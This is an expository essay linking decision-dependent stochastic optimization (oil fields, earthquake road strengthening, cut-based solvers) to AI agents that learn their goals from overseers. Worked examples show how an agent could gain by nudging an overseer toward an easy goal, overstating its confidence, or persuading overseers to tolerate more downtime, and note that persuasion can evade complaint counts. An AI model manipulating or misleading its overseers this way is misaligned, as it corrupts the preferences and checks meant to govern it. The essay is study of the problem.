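# Optimization under endogenous uncertainty as a model of agents that can influence the goals they learn

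## Decisions that change their own uncertainty, and agents that learn their goals

Optimization under uncertainty is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how to make good decisions before all the relevant facts are known. For example, a shop must order stock before it knows how many customers will come. Most of the theory assumes that the decision does not affect the probabilities of the outcomes, as when the size of the shop's order has no effect on how many customers come. Uncertainty is *endogenous*, or decision-dependent, if the decision changes either these probabilities or the time at which the decision maker learns the outcome. A shop that sets its price as well as its stock faces endogenous uncertainty, because a higher price drives some customers away.

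An AI agent seems to be in this position too if it learns what people want and can persuade or mislead the people it learns from. Its behaviour affects the evidence about its goal, and therefore the goal it ends up pursuing. Operations researchers have studied the mathematics of such loops since at least the 1980s, mostly for oil fields, factories and road networks.

### The general problem

A problem of this kind has a decision x and a random parameter ξ, whose value the decision maker does not yet know. A function f(x, ξ) gives the loss from choosing x when the parameter turns out to be ξ. Constraints limit the allowed decisions, for instance to those that stay within a budget. A constraint can also involve the random parameter, as when a builder must pick a design with at least a 95 percent probability of carrying its load.

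The ordinary problem is then:

minimize E[f(x, ξ)] over the allowed x, where ξ follows the distribution P

The letter E stands for the expected value, the average cost over all the values that ξ might take, each weighted by its probability. (Maximizing an expected payoff is the same problem with the sign reversed.) P is the same whatever the decision maker does, and the uncertainty is for that reason called exogenous. The Czech mathematician Jitka Dupačová set this problem beside its endogenous counterpart in *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty* (2006), and on paper the change is tiny:

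minimize E[f(x, ξ)] over the allowed x, where ξ follows the distribution D(x)

D is the *distribution map*, which assigns to each decision the distribution that results from it. The notation comes from machine learning, where *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses it for predictions that alter what they predict. In that framework the map is fixed, so the same decision produces the same distribution whenever it is made.

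The decision now appears in two places, and it can lower the expected cost either by suiting the existing odds or by changing them so that a low cost is easy to get. Nearly all of the subject's difficulty, in both fields, comes from changing the odds.

Varaiya and Wets (1988), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Approaches and Computation*, gave an early statement of this problem and remarked that it had received little attention. They noted that calculating the expected cost of any one decision is no harder than when decisions don't affect the uncertainty. But the problem loses convexity, the bowl shape that ensures an algorithm moving downhill will reach the bottom, so many standard solution methods no longer apply.

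*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) studies a seller of several products, where raising the price of one lowers demand for it and may raise demand for its substitutes. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) studies a manufacturer that decides which plants can make which products. A plant with many products loses capacity to changeovers, and a product made abroad may sell worse because of tariffs or buyers' views of its country of origin. The manufacturer's decision therefore changes both the supply and the demand it has to plan for.

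Ignoring the effect matters somewhat in practice. In an illustrative case from Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues, the best design with the endogenous effects included beat the best design without them by up to 3.2 percent. Rahimian and Mehrotra compared cautious models with and without the dependence, and found that including it gave average improvements on fresh data of up to 11 percent for the seller and 7 percent for a company choosing where to put its facilities. Including the dependence also took between 2 and 25 times as much computing time on the seller's medium and large problems. These gains are modest, and they come from test problems in which the researchers specified how decisions affect demand. A planner who has to estimate that relation from data could do worse.

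### Changing the odds and finding out the facts

A decision can affect uncertainty by changing the probabilities (*Type 1* problems) or by changing only when, or whether, a fixed unknown is revealed (*Type 2* problems). *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) cites a 2018 taxonomy of these classes by Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard, which includes an oil reservoir as one example.

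The reservoir holds a fixed amount of oil, but the company that owns the field does not know how much. It can learn more by drilling an expensive test well, which removes almost no oil. Because the company gets this information only if it drills, the uncertainty is Type 2. The company must also choose a drilling method, and some methods can open leaks between layers of the ground, through which part of the oil is permanently lost. This choice changes how much oil the company is likely to recover, which makes the uncertainty Type 1. If the company must decide about test wells and drilling methods together, it faces both kinds, and the taxonomy calls this mixture *Type 3*. The paper that proposed the taxonomy reports no known Type 3 problem in the literature, but *A Node Formulation for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Pantuso, 2021) describes a 1998 paper by Jonsbråten,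 Wets and Woodruff as covering both effects.

Whether an uncertainty counts as endogenous depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. The same taxonomy gives the example of a dam. An engineer can treat the river's inflow, which does not depend on the dam, as an exogenous random parameter and let the design determine what a flood does to the structure. The engineer can also treat "the dam breaks" as the random event, in which case a stronger design lowers its probability. Both descriptions are reasonable. Anyone who models human feedback has a similar choice, and can treat a person's answer as a given or as something the agent helped to bring about.

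Most of the early work concerned Type 2. The 1998 paper has a factory that makes goods in several sizes and can cut down a larger item to fill an order for a smaller one. Dupačová describes the decision about which sizes to produce as selecting the probability distribution of the costs. In Goel and Grossmann's *A stochastic programming approach to planning of offshore gas field developments* (2004), the investor's decisions determine when the uncertainty about the reserves resolves, and so determine the shape of the scenario tree, the branching diagram of possible futures used in the calculation. Goel and Grossmann state in *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs* that the standard approach to stochastic programming cannot handle this. Pantuso, like Fatemi-Anaraki and colleagues, takes the division into two kinds of influence from Goel and Grossmann's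 2006 paper.

Salo and colleagues wrote that problems in which decisions change the probabilities were much less explored than problems about the timing of information, and in 2026 Rahimian and Mehrotra still called the literature on changed probabilities sparse. That literature is the more relevant of the two to manipulation, because an agent that persuades its overseer is changing probabilities.

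### Agents that learn what to aim for

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function defines how much reward each course of events earns. A good reward function is hard to write by hand. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare the task to designing the scoring rules of a game, where the designer writes rules that look sensible and the agent finds a simple trick that scores well without doing what the designer intended. In *value learning*, the agent instead learns its reward function, or the limits on what it may do, from evidence such as human behaviour and feedback.

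Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes it, recovers a reward function from data that an expert generates by acting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two outputs or courses of action they prefer, and a model trained to predict these choices provides the reward function. Both methods leave the true reward hidden. Because the agent does not know the designer's true reward function, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models it as a random variable, which makes it resemble ξ in the general problem.

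The usual assumption has been that ξ is exogenous. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reviews earlier attempts to model uncertain and error-prone humans and observes that all of them assume the human's way of acting is fixed over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that existing methods treat preferences as static, even though people change their minds and AI systems can contribute to the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about a system's effect on later preferences and beliefs, and proposes limits on how far a system may shift them.

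Some experimental evidence suggests that human feedback can be influenced. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports interventions with a harmless purpose, which was to get people to state preferences in the form that the learning algorithm assumes. When researchers trained people to follow one of two preference models, their stated preferences came to fit that model closely, whichever one was chosen. The experiment shows that people's answers can be changed deliberately, but not that their underlying preferences changed, and an agent that sees only the answers would have trouble telling the difference.

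This matters mainly when an agent acts while it is still learning its reward, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues consider. The human's feedback then becomes something the agent can optimize, because by influencing the feedback it can influence the reward used to judge its later actions.

Put side by side, the parts of the two problems match up as follows.

| Optimization under endogenous uncertainty | An agent that learns its goals |
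|---|---|
| Decision x | Policy, the rule by which the agent acts |
| Random parameter ξ | The reward function, or the limit on behaviour, that the agent is learning |
| Payoff for x, given ξ | How well the policy scores under that reward function |
| Distribution map D(x) | The effect of the agent's behaviour on the feedback, and through it on the learned reward |
| Type 2: a test well | A question that brings out a preference the person already has |
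| Type 1: a drilling method that damages the reservoir | Pressure or persuasion that changes the answer, or the preference itself |

This correspondence is an inference from the definitions in each field. Nobody in either field has proved it, and no paper appears to make the whole translation, though some come close. Despite its title, *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) presents a method that learns customer demand, not an agent's goals. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) applies the idea of performative prediction to AI safety, but only for AI systems that are restricted to making forecasts and whose forecasts may affect the outcome.

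The match is also loose because nobody can observe a person's reward function directly. An oil company eventually pumps the field and sees how much oil there was, but RLHF has to approximate the reward function from stated preferences. An agent that has distorted those answers may therefore never encounter the evidence that would correct the error.

### A bridge and an overseer

A small calculation shows what the analogy brings out and what it hides. Suppose that a parameter has two possible values, "easy" and "hard", each with probability 0.5. The decision maker receives 10 if it is easy and 1 if it is hard. (These payoffs follow an example from Armstrong and colleagues, in which a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and banking is the goal that pays more readily.) Doing nothing is worth

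0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

For a price of 1, the decision maker can raise the probability of "easy" to 0.9. That is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 8.1

So the decision maker should spend, and would still come out ahead at any price below 3.6.

The parameter could instead be whether a bridge will hold. If it holds, the haulage firm's lorries get through and the firm earns 10; if not, they take a longer route and the firm earns 1. Spending 1 to reinforce the bridge is ordinary prudence. Pantuso lists several papers on this sort of decision, in which a planner strengthens the links of a network so that disasters are less likely to break them.

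The parameter could instead be what an overseer wants. The overseer will come to prefer one of two jobs, and the agent's reward is high for the easy one. Spending 1 now nudges the overseer towards that job. Most people would call the spending maintenance in the first case and manipulation in this one, but the decisions, probabilities and payoffs are the same, so software given both problems in symbols would recommend the same thing in each.

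The two cases differ in what the parameter represents. The haulage firm wanted its lorries across the river before anyone touched the bridge, and it judges the repair by that same aim afterwards. In the overseer's case, the parameter is the wish by which success is measured. When an overseer who would have asked for the hard job ends up asking for the easy one, the calculation includes a gain of 9 but leaves out how the easy job would have scored by the wish they would otherwise have had. Changing these odds may sometimes be acceptable, though. An overseer might drop the hard job because the agent truthfully told them it would take three years, and the figures 0.5 and 0.9 would look the same in that case.

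If the agent instead gave up the same 1 unit of value to ask an honest question, which reveals whether the parameter is easy or hard without changing it, the expected value would fall to 4.5, because nothing in the example depends on the answer. Type 2 information is worthwhile only when a later decision can use it, whereas Type 1 influence can be worthwhile by itself. An agent that simply maximizes expected reward may therefore have a reason to steer its overseer when it has no reason to ask a question.

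### Four answers to the agent's own influence

A good decision can be defined in two ways. The *anticipating optimum* is the decision that does best when its effect on the distribution is taken into account. A *stable point* is a decision that is best for the distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed. Following Perdomo and colleagues, machine learning researchers call a model of the first kind performatively optimal and a model of the second kind performatively stable. The optimal and stable models can differ.

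The two do not coincide in the example. The anticipating optimum is to spend, which yields 8.1. But if the probability of "easy" is held at 0.9, the level that spending produces, then spending seems wasteful, because not spending would yield 9.1. Not spending is the only stable point. It leaves the probability at 0.5 and yields 5.5, whereas spending with the probability fixed at 0.5 would yield 4.5. Whether this result is desirable depends on what the example represents. With the bridge, the stable choice passes up a repair worth 2.6, while with the overseer, it leaves the overseer's wishes alone.

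Researchers have, in effect, taken different positions on what an optimizer should do about its own influence. Operations research mostly includes D(x) in the model as accurately as possible and looks for the optimum that anticipates this influence. Perdomo and colleagues study retraining that settles at a stable point, where the decision maker responds to the current probabilities without accounting for how its decisions change them. Armstrong and colleagues would remove the influence by making the learned reward depend only on facts the agent does not control. They call a learning process with this property uninfluenceable, and they call one riggable if the agent's policy can change its expected result.

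Carroll and colleagues doubt that a formula can be chosen first. If the overseer wanted the hard job on Monday but, after a week with the agent, is sincerely happy with the easy one on Friday, somebody has to decide which preference to judge the agent's conduct by before anyone can tell whether the 8.1 measures a success.

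## The case for planning around one's own influence

Most operations researchers would say that the 8.1 does measure a success, at least for the bridge, because the firm spent the money to change the odds. Peeta, Salman and colleagues (2010), in *Pre-disaster Investment Decisions for Strengthening a Highway Network*, ask which roads Istanbul should reinforce before its next big earthquake. In their model, each stretch of road, or link, survives the earthquake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Strengthening the bridges on a link raises that probability to 1, and spending has no other effect. If the probabilities were fixed, as they are in a model with exogenous uncertainty, every spending plan would score the same, including the plan to spend nothing, so the model could not help the city choose which roads to reinforce.

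Many other problems have this form. *Fortifying Critical Infrastructure Networks with Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis* (2025) looks for the best set of measures to lower the probability of disruption at Finnish railway stations. Medal and Affar (2024), in *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities*, study how to divide protection among facilities or network links.

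In other cases the influence is a side effect. *Production planning under demand and endogenous supply uncertainty* (Hewitt and Pantuso, 2025) considers a company that orders goods from several factories. Only some of what each factory makes is good enough to sell. That share may rise with the size of the order, because workers improve with practice, or fall, because machines wear out and workers tire. A planner who treats the share as fixed is relying on a number that the order will change.

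### Three ways to write the dependence

Suppose the random parameter can take finitely many values, or scenarios, and scenario s has probability p_s. Operations researchers have three main ways to make these probabilities depend on the decision.

The modeller can let the decision select one distribution from a finite list. This means dividing the allowed decisions into groups X_1, X_2 and so on, and attaching a distribution to each group:

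p_s(x) = p_s,d whenever x belongs to group X_d

In the Istanbul model, each link's chance of survival depends on whether the city strengthens it. The link survives with probability p + (q − p)y, where p is the original probability, q is the improved one, and y is 1 if the city strengthens the link and 0 if it does not.

The modeller can also turn a parameter of the distribution, such as its mean or its spread, into a decision. If F(v | a) is the probability that the random quantity is at most v when the parameter is a, and scenario s stands for the values between l_s and u_s, then:

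p_s(a) = F(u_s | a) − F(l_s | a)

*A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (Abtahi, Rahimian and Khademi, 2026) models a company that is deciding where to open facilities and can pay for research into local demand. In the standard case, n units of research reduce the variance of demand from σ² to σ²/n and leave the mean unchanged.

The remaining option is to start from prior probabilities and distort them. An affine distortion multiplies the probability of every scenario in a chosen set G by a factor y, and rescales the others so that the total is still 1. If P(G) is the prior probability of the whole set, then:

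p_s(y) = y × p_s for scenarios in G

p_s(y) = p_s × (1 − y × P(G)) / (1 − P(G)) for all others

The nudge to the overseer, which raised the probability of "easy" from 0.5 to 0.9, is a distortion with y = 1.8. A convex combination instead mixes several complete distributions, using weights that the decision maker chooses:

p_s(y) = y_1 × p_1,s + y_2 × p_2,s + …, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1

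This suits a population made up of different groups, such as commuters and tourists, when the decision can change the size of each group.

### A road with two links

A small example shows why these problems are hard. A town's only road to the hospital has two links, A and B, one after the other. Each survives an earthquake with probability 0.5, and full strengthening raises this to 0.9. Let y_A and y_B be the amounts of strengthening, from 0 to 1. If the links fail independently, the road stays open with probability

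(0.5 + 0.4y_A) × (0.5 + 0.4y_B) = 0.25 + 0.2y_A + 0.2y_B + 0.16y_A y_B

Suppose that a journey costs 10 if the road is open and 60 if the patient has to go by helicopter, and that fully strengthening a link costs 12. The total expected cost is then

47.5 + 2y_A + 2y_B − 8y_A y_B

Each link's survival probability is linear in the money spent on it, but multiplying the two probabilities creates the term y_A y_B, so the total cost is not linear. It is not convex either. Half-strengthening both links costs 47.5, but if the total were convex, it would cost at most 45.5, the average of doing nothing (47.5) and fully strengthening both (43.5).

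An algorithm that starts from doing nothing and accepts only improvements will stay there, because strengthening one link alone raises the total to 49.5. It would miss the best plan, which is to strengthen both links. Peeta and colleagues accept a similar risk in exchange for speed. They add up the benefits of strengthening each link alone, and acknowledge that this omits the effect of strengthening several together.

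Investments can also make each other redundant. Schichl and Sellmann, in *Predisaster Preparation of Transportation Networks*, give an example with two routes between the same places. One route uses links a and b, the other uses only link c, and a link survives only if someone has invested in it. Investing in link a is worthwhile only if b is safe and c is not, so a planner cannot rank the links one at a time.

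The products get longer as the network grows. Peeta and colleagues' larger network has 30 links, which gives more than a billion possible combinations of open and closed roads, and the probability of each is a product of 30 factors. They estimated the benefit of each investment from a million random combinations. Schichl and Sellmann later grouped the combinations that leave the same shortest route, and found provably optimal plans for all six versions of the Istanbul problem in a total of less than half a second. When losing every route carried a high penalty, raising the budget from 10 to 30 percent of the cost of strengthening every link cut the total expected route cost from 212 to 78. Non-convexity rules out the standard guarantees, but exploiting a problem's structure can sometimes make up for their loss.

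### Solving the problem with cuts

If the decision selects from a list of distributions, the simplest method is enumeration. For each distribution, the planner finds the best decision among those that produce it, then compares these decisions. The two-link road has only four cases if each link is either strengthened or not. But seven factories with five production levels each give 5⁷ = 78,125 distributions, and solving a separate problem for each soon becomes impractical.

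Pantuso and Hewitt (2025), in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, avoid most of this work by adapting a standard algorithm. It applies when a decision has an immediate cost and leads to a later cost that depends on chance. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the later cost that is never too high, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the decision with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated later cost.
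2. Look up which distribution that decision produces.
3. Calculate the true expected later cost under that distribution.
4. If the estimate was too low, add a better lower bound, called a cut, and start again. If the estimate was right, stop.

The new feature is that each cut applies only to decisions that produce the same distribution. Stopping is safe once no other decision looks better, because the estimates for the other decisions never exceed their true costs.

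Pantuso and Hewitt illustrate the method with a decision x that costs x now and affects the random quantity ξ. If x is between 0.5 and 3, ξ is 4 with probability 0.7 and 12 with probability 0.3. If x is between 3.5 and 10, ξ is 10 with probability 0.3 and 18 with probability 0.7. The later cost is ξ − x if x is at most (ξ − 2)/2, and x + 2 otherwise. The algorithm needs four rounds to solve this example.

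| Round | Trial x | Estimated later cost | True expected later cost | New cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.9 | At least 6.4 − x in the low range |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 12.1 | At least 15.6 − x in the high range |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.2 | At least 5 + 0.4x in the low range |
| 4 | 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | None needed |

The best decision is x = 1, with a total cost of 6.4. A single cut ruled out the whole high range by setting a lower bound of 15.6 on the total cost of any decision there.

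In larger tests, Pantuso and Hewitt compared their method with CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 2,480 production planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. On the simplest type of problem, their method solved every case, in an average of 0.04 seconds, while CPLEX solved 91 percent. When the company also had to ship goods to five places, their method solved 96 percent and CPLEX 32 percent. When the company made goods in batches and paid for transport by the vehicle, their method solved all the problems and CPLEX half. Their method used one processor thread, while CPLEX used up to 32. All the problems their method failed to solve had 3,125 distributions.

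These results show that an optimizer can plan around its own influence on a large scale once it knows that influence. Pantuso and Hewitt's algorithm takes the distribution for each combination of production levels as given. A company might estimate these distributions from its records, but nobody has a comparable list of how each possible action would change what an overseer wants.

### The leader's advantage

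In game theory, the anticipating optimum is the leader's best move in a Stackelberg game. The leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and responds. The leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible move, then chooses the move with the best result. If x is the leader's move and D(x) is the follower's response, this is the endogenous problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* describes the anticipating optimum as a Stackelberg equilibrium between the organization that deploys a predictive model and the population that reacts to it.

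*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) draws the same parallel but calls the leader's solution a Nash equilibrium. That term normally means that each side's choice is best when the other's is held fixed, which is closer to a stable point. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) shows that its version of a stable point is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium between an optimizer and an agent that responds to it.

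A leader has a strong reason to plan around its influence, because the anticipating optimum by definition never has a higher loss than a stable point and often has a lower one. But this comparison covers only the leader's loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss firms that use an algorithm to judge people, who can change how they look to the algorithm by spending effort or money. They cite a finding by Jagadeesan and colleagues that the decision rules optimal for the firm if everyone responds with perfect rationality place the greatest burden on the people judged, compared with the optimal rules under a broad class of other assumptions about behaviour.

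An earthquake can't be made worse off, so the Istanbul planners can ignore the follower's side of the game, but an agent that learns from people has to consider theirs. The leader may itself be a learning agent, as in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024), where one agent commits to a policy and a second adapts to it.

### When the parameter is the reward

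Now let the random parameter be R, the reward function that an agent will have learned after dealing with an overseer. Let V(π, R) be how well a policy π scores under R. An agent that maximizes its expected learned reward solves this problem:

maximize E[V(π, R)] over the allowed π, where R follows the distribution D(π)

This is a Type 1 problem if the agent's behaviour changes the probabilities of the different reward functions. The papers on roads and factories do not consider such an agent, but its incentive follows from the formula. Suppose that the agent can shift an amount δ of probability from a hard reward function to an easy one, at a price k. If it can score V_easy under one and V_hard under the other, the shift is worthwhile whenever

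δ × (V_easy − V_hard) > k

In the overseer example, the left side is 0.4 × 9, which is the break-even price of 3.6.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a decision's performance into two parts: how well it does under the current distribution, and the gain from moving to a new one. They call improving the first part "learning" and call the second part "steering." At the current odds, making the nudge scores 4.5, which is 1 less than doing nothing. Steering then adds 3.6. The whole improvement comes from changing which job the overseer is likely to want, since the agent is no better at either job.

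The direction of the incentive can even depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a programmer adds 20 to every score under the hard reward function. The best way to do the hard job stays the same, because all the options gain equally. But the agent can now score 21 under the hard reward function and still only 10 under the easy one, so it has a reason to push the overseer towards the hard job. In the bridge example, by contrast, adding 20 to the payoff for a collapse would describe a different situation, in which somebody pays the firm when its bridge collapses.

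### Who owns the objective

The bridge and the overseer differ because operations research usually assumes, without stating it, that the objective belongs to the decision maker and the random parameter is only a fact about the world. The Istanbul planners decide how much each route matters and how bad it is to lose one, so changing the probability that a bridge survives overrides nobody. A learned reward breaks this assumption because an agent that changes the reward changes its own instructions.

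Commercial problems fall somewhere in between. A shop's customers have a stake in what they are led to buy, but they don't set the shop's objective. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to competition cases about this kind of steering. The European Union's General Court found against Google for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the US Federal Trade Commission has accused Amazon of steering shoppers away from some offers. In a thought experiment based partly on measured clicks, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate that Google could influence about 30 percent of a rival shopping site's traffic. So even where the objective clearly belongs to the firm, people may object to how the firm changes the odds. An overseer can also object that the agent was supposed to get its objective from them.

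### Putting a price on influence

A defender of planning can reply that the fault lies in the model, which leaves out the harm of manipulation. The modeller could charge the agent for its influence:

maximize E[V(π, R)] − λ × distance between D(π) and D(π₀)

Here π₀ is a baseline policy and λ sets the size of the penalty for influence. Alternatively, the modeller could forbid any policy that moves the distribution beyond a set limit. Abtahi and colleagues use similar devices, charging their planner for each unit of research and capping the amount. But their charge is a real cost to the company, whereas a penalty for manipulation would have to represent harm to someone else.

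In the overseer example, an extra penalty of 3 would deter the nudge, which has a net gain of only 2.6. If the easy job were worth 20 instead of 10, the net gain would be 6.6 and the same penalty would fail. A strict ban on influencing the overseer would work whatever the payoffs, but it would also stop the agent from truthfully saying that the hard job will take three years, if that might change the overseer's mind. To permit the warning and forbid the nudge, the model would have to represent how the agent changed the odds as well as the size of the change.

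Either device also requires an estimate of what the overseer would have wanted if the agent had behaved differently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define *performative power* as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data with any action open to it. Measuring it requires causal inference, and testing any one action gives only a lower bound. They also report that past records can reveal the effect of predictions on outcomes under some conditions, such as when the predictions were suitably randomized, but that this guarantee fails for continuous predictions with no random element. An agent that always treats its overseer the same way could face the same difficulty, since its records would contain no other treatment to compare. The agent could vary its treatment at random, which would help but would mean experimenting on the overseer.

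Somebody also has to set the penalty or the limit, and the agent must not be able to influence that choice. If it learned λ from the same overseer, it could reduce the penalty by persuading them that its influence was harmless.

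## When decisions loosen constraints or shrink uncertainty sets

Many limits on an agent's behaviour depend on something uncertain, such as how much disruption people will accept, and the agent's decisions can change that uncertainty. Talking an overseer into relaxing a limit is one example. Loosening a limit is a more dependable source of gain than changing a reward. If the agent's reward function stays the same, a looser limit never makes its best available result worse, because it can still do everything it could do before. An agent can gain from influencing a learned limit only by loosening it, whereas the change to a learned reward that benefits the agent can depend on how a programmer scaled the scores.

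### Constraints under uncertainty

Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers. The work requires downtime, and the agent gets more done with more downtime. Its overseer will tolerate up to T hours a month, but the agent does not know T. It has to choose its monthly hours of downtime, h, so that h ≤ T.

A *robust* constraint must hold for every value in an *uncertainty set*, the range of values that the planner considers possible. If the tolerance could be anywhere from 6 to 14 hours, the agent may use at most 6. The planner doesn't need probabilities for this, as Zhang and Feng (2020) explain in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*. They add that the planner's objective can still be to minimize the average cost, even when a constraint must hold in every case.

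A *chance constraint* must hold with at least a certain probability, such as 0.95. If the tolerance is normally distributed with a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 2, the agent may use at most 10 − 1.645 × 2 = 6.71 hours. A planner who does not trust any single distribution can use an *ambiguity set*, a collection of plausible distributions, and require the constraint to hold with that probability under the worst of them. If the mean could be anything from 9 to 11, the worst case is 9, and the limit falls to 5.71 hours.

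All of these have decision-dependent forms. Let x be the agent's whole decision, including what it says to the overseer:

h ≤ T for every T in U(x)

P(h ≤ T) ≥ 0.95, where T follows D(x)

P(h ≤ T) ≥ 0.95 under every distribution in A(x)

So far, the uncertainty set U, the distribution D and the ambiguity set A have been fixed. When the agent's decisions can change them, it can meet the constraint either by using less downtime or by changing what the constraint requires.

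### Controlling uncertainty on a road network

Nohadani and Sharma (2018), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, study uncertainty sets of this form:

U(x) = all ξ that satisfy Dξ ≤ d + Δx

Here D is a matrix of coefficients that, together with the constants d, sets linear limits on the uncertain quantities. Δ specifies how far each limit moves when the planner changes x. Nohadani and Sharma prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so large cases can be very hard to solve, but they find more efficient methods for yes-or-no decisions that lower the upper limits. They call the deliberate use of such decisions *proactive uncertainty control*.

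One example is a traveller who wants the shortest route from A to B. Any road may turn out up to 50 percent longer than normal, but the percentage increases on all roads add up to at most 50. The traveller can also pick one road and reduce its maximum increase from 50 to 10 percent.

| Plan | Route | Normal length | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the uncertainty | A–C–B | 95 | 95 + 0.5 × 64 = 127 |
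| Prepare for the worst case | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 97.4 + 0.5 × 25.5 = 110.15 |
| Prepare for the worst case and control road C–B | A–E–C–B | 95.3 | 95.3 + 0.4 × 16 + 0.1 × 64 = 108.1 |

(Nohadani and Sharma's text once gives the last figure as 108.5, but the lengths in their table add up to 108.1.)

The traveller has to choose the route and the control together. Without the control, the A–E–C–B route has a worst case of 127.3, slightly worse than ignoring the uncertainty. Controlling C–B but staying on the A–C–B route gives a worst case of 113.8, which is worse than the robust route with no control.

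Nohadani and Sharma suggest the same kind of uncertainty set for strengthening fragile roads before a disaster and for paying for more accurate measurements. The set contains only the values that remain possible, so it doesn't distinguish values ruled out by a repair from values ruled out by a measurement. But a repair can guarantee that a road will be at most 10 percent longer than normal, whereas a measurement might reveal that it is 40 percent longer.

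Zhang and Feng describe measurement differently, stressing that learning conditions the probability distribution without altering it. In one of their examples, a company wants to build a large factory whose capacity it cannot know in advance, and it can first build a small pilot plant. The pilot narrows the possible capacities to a band, but the company can't choose a favourable band because its position depends on how the pilot performs.

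### How an agent could gain more downtime

The agent that maintains the computers starts with a limit of 6.71 hours, which it could raise by asking its overseer questions. Suppose the answers leave a standard deviation of only 1 hour. (This would take four units of research under the rule Abtahi and colleagues use for market research, in which n units divide the variance by n.) The agent's limit is then its new estimate minus 1.645 hours. Across overseers, the new estimate averages 10 hours, so the limit averages 8.36. With some overseers, however, the limit will fall. If the answers bring the estimate down to 7, the agent may use only 5.36 hours.

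Someone could also set the standard deviation to 1 even though nobody has learned anything, perhaps because the agent overstated its confidence or a statistical model fit poorly. The formula again gives 8.36 hours, but the true standard deviation is still 2, so the downtime will exceed the overseer's tolerance about 21 percent of the time.

The agent could also persuade overseers to tolerate more. If it raises their mean tolerance to 12 hours and leaves the standard deviation at 2, the limit becomes 8.71 hours. At that limit, 5 percent of overseers would object under their new tolerances, but about 26 percent would have objected under their old ones.

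| What the agent does | Limit, in hours | Violations of current tolerance | Violations of original tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.71 | 5% | 5% |
| Asks and learns | 8.36 on average | 5% | 5% |
| Claims precision it lacks | 8.36 | 21% | 21% |
| Persuades | 8.71 | 5% | 26% |

A company that counted complaints could catch the false precision, since about 21 in every 100 overseers would object instead of 5. The count would look normal after the persuasion, so to detect that, the company would need a record of what the overseers were willing to accept before the agent spoke to them. Even that record would not show whether the agent did anything wrong, because the agent might have truthfully explained that the downtime prevents data loss.

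### Tolerance that grows with exposure

People also get used to things without anyone persuading them. Suppose that after a month with h hours of downtime, the overseers' mean tolerance is 10 + 0.5h hours. In the first month, the agent uses 6.71 hours. This raises the limit to 10.07 hours for the second month, then to 11.74 and 12.58 in the next two, and it eventually approaches 13.42. Only 5 percent of overseers then object to that much downtime, but about 96 percent would have objected to it at the start.

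Each month this agent takes the overseers' current tolerance as fixed and uses as much downtime as the constraint allows, without ever planning to influence anyone. An agent that planned ahead would choose the same level, since 13.42 is the largest h that satisfies h ≤ 10 + 0.5h − 3.29, so the stable point and the anticipating optimum are the same here. The stable point did not change the overseer's wishes when the overseer was choosing between an easy and a hard job, but it does not protect against a limit that drifts.

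In *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) analyse a general version in which each limit is the expected value of a quantity that the decision affects. They prove that solving the problem repeatedly converges to a stable point if the objective and the limits respond weakly enough to the decision. In the downtime example, each hour of exposure must raise the tolerance by less than an hour, or the limit will rise forever.

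Research on such constraints is fairly recent. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (2023) says that work on performative prediction has neglected them. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) seeks the most aggressive threshold for using a predictive model that still keeps the expected loss within a bound, even though using the model changes the data. If the loss depends on how people feel after they adapt, the 13.42 hours could satisfy such a guarantee.

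### When the dependence is worth modelling

Ambiguity sets can also make the objective more cautious. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, Luo and Mehrotra (2018) study this problem:

minimize f(x) + the largest value of E[c(x, ξ)] under any distribution in A(x)

Here f(x) is the part of the cost the planner knows, and c(x, ξ) is the part that depends on chance. The planner assumes the worst distribution in the set will apply. Luo and Mehrotra cover five kinds of ambiguity set. Some restrict features of the distribution, such as its mean and variance, while others include every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution. A decision can move the centre of such a set or change its size. In the downtime example, persuasion moves the centre and false precision shrinks the set.

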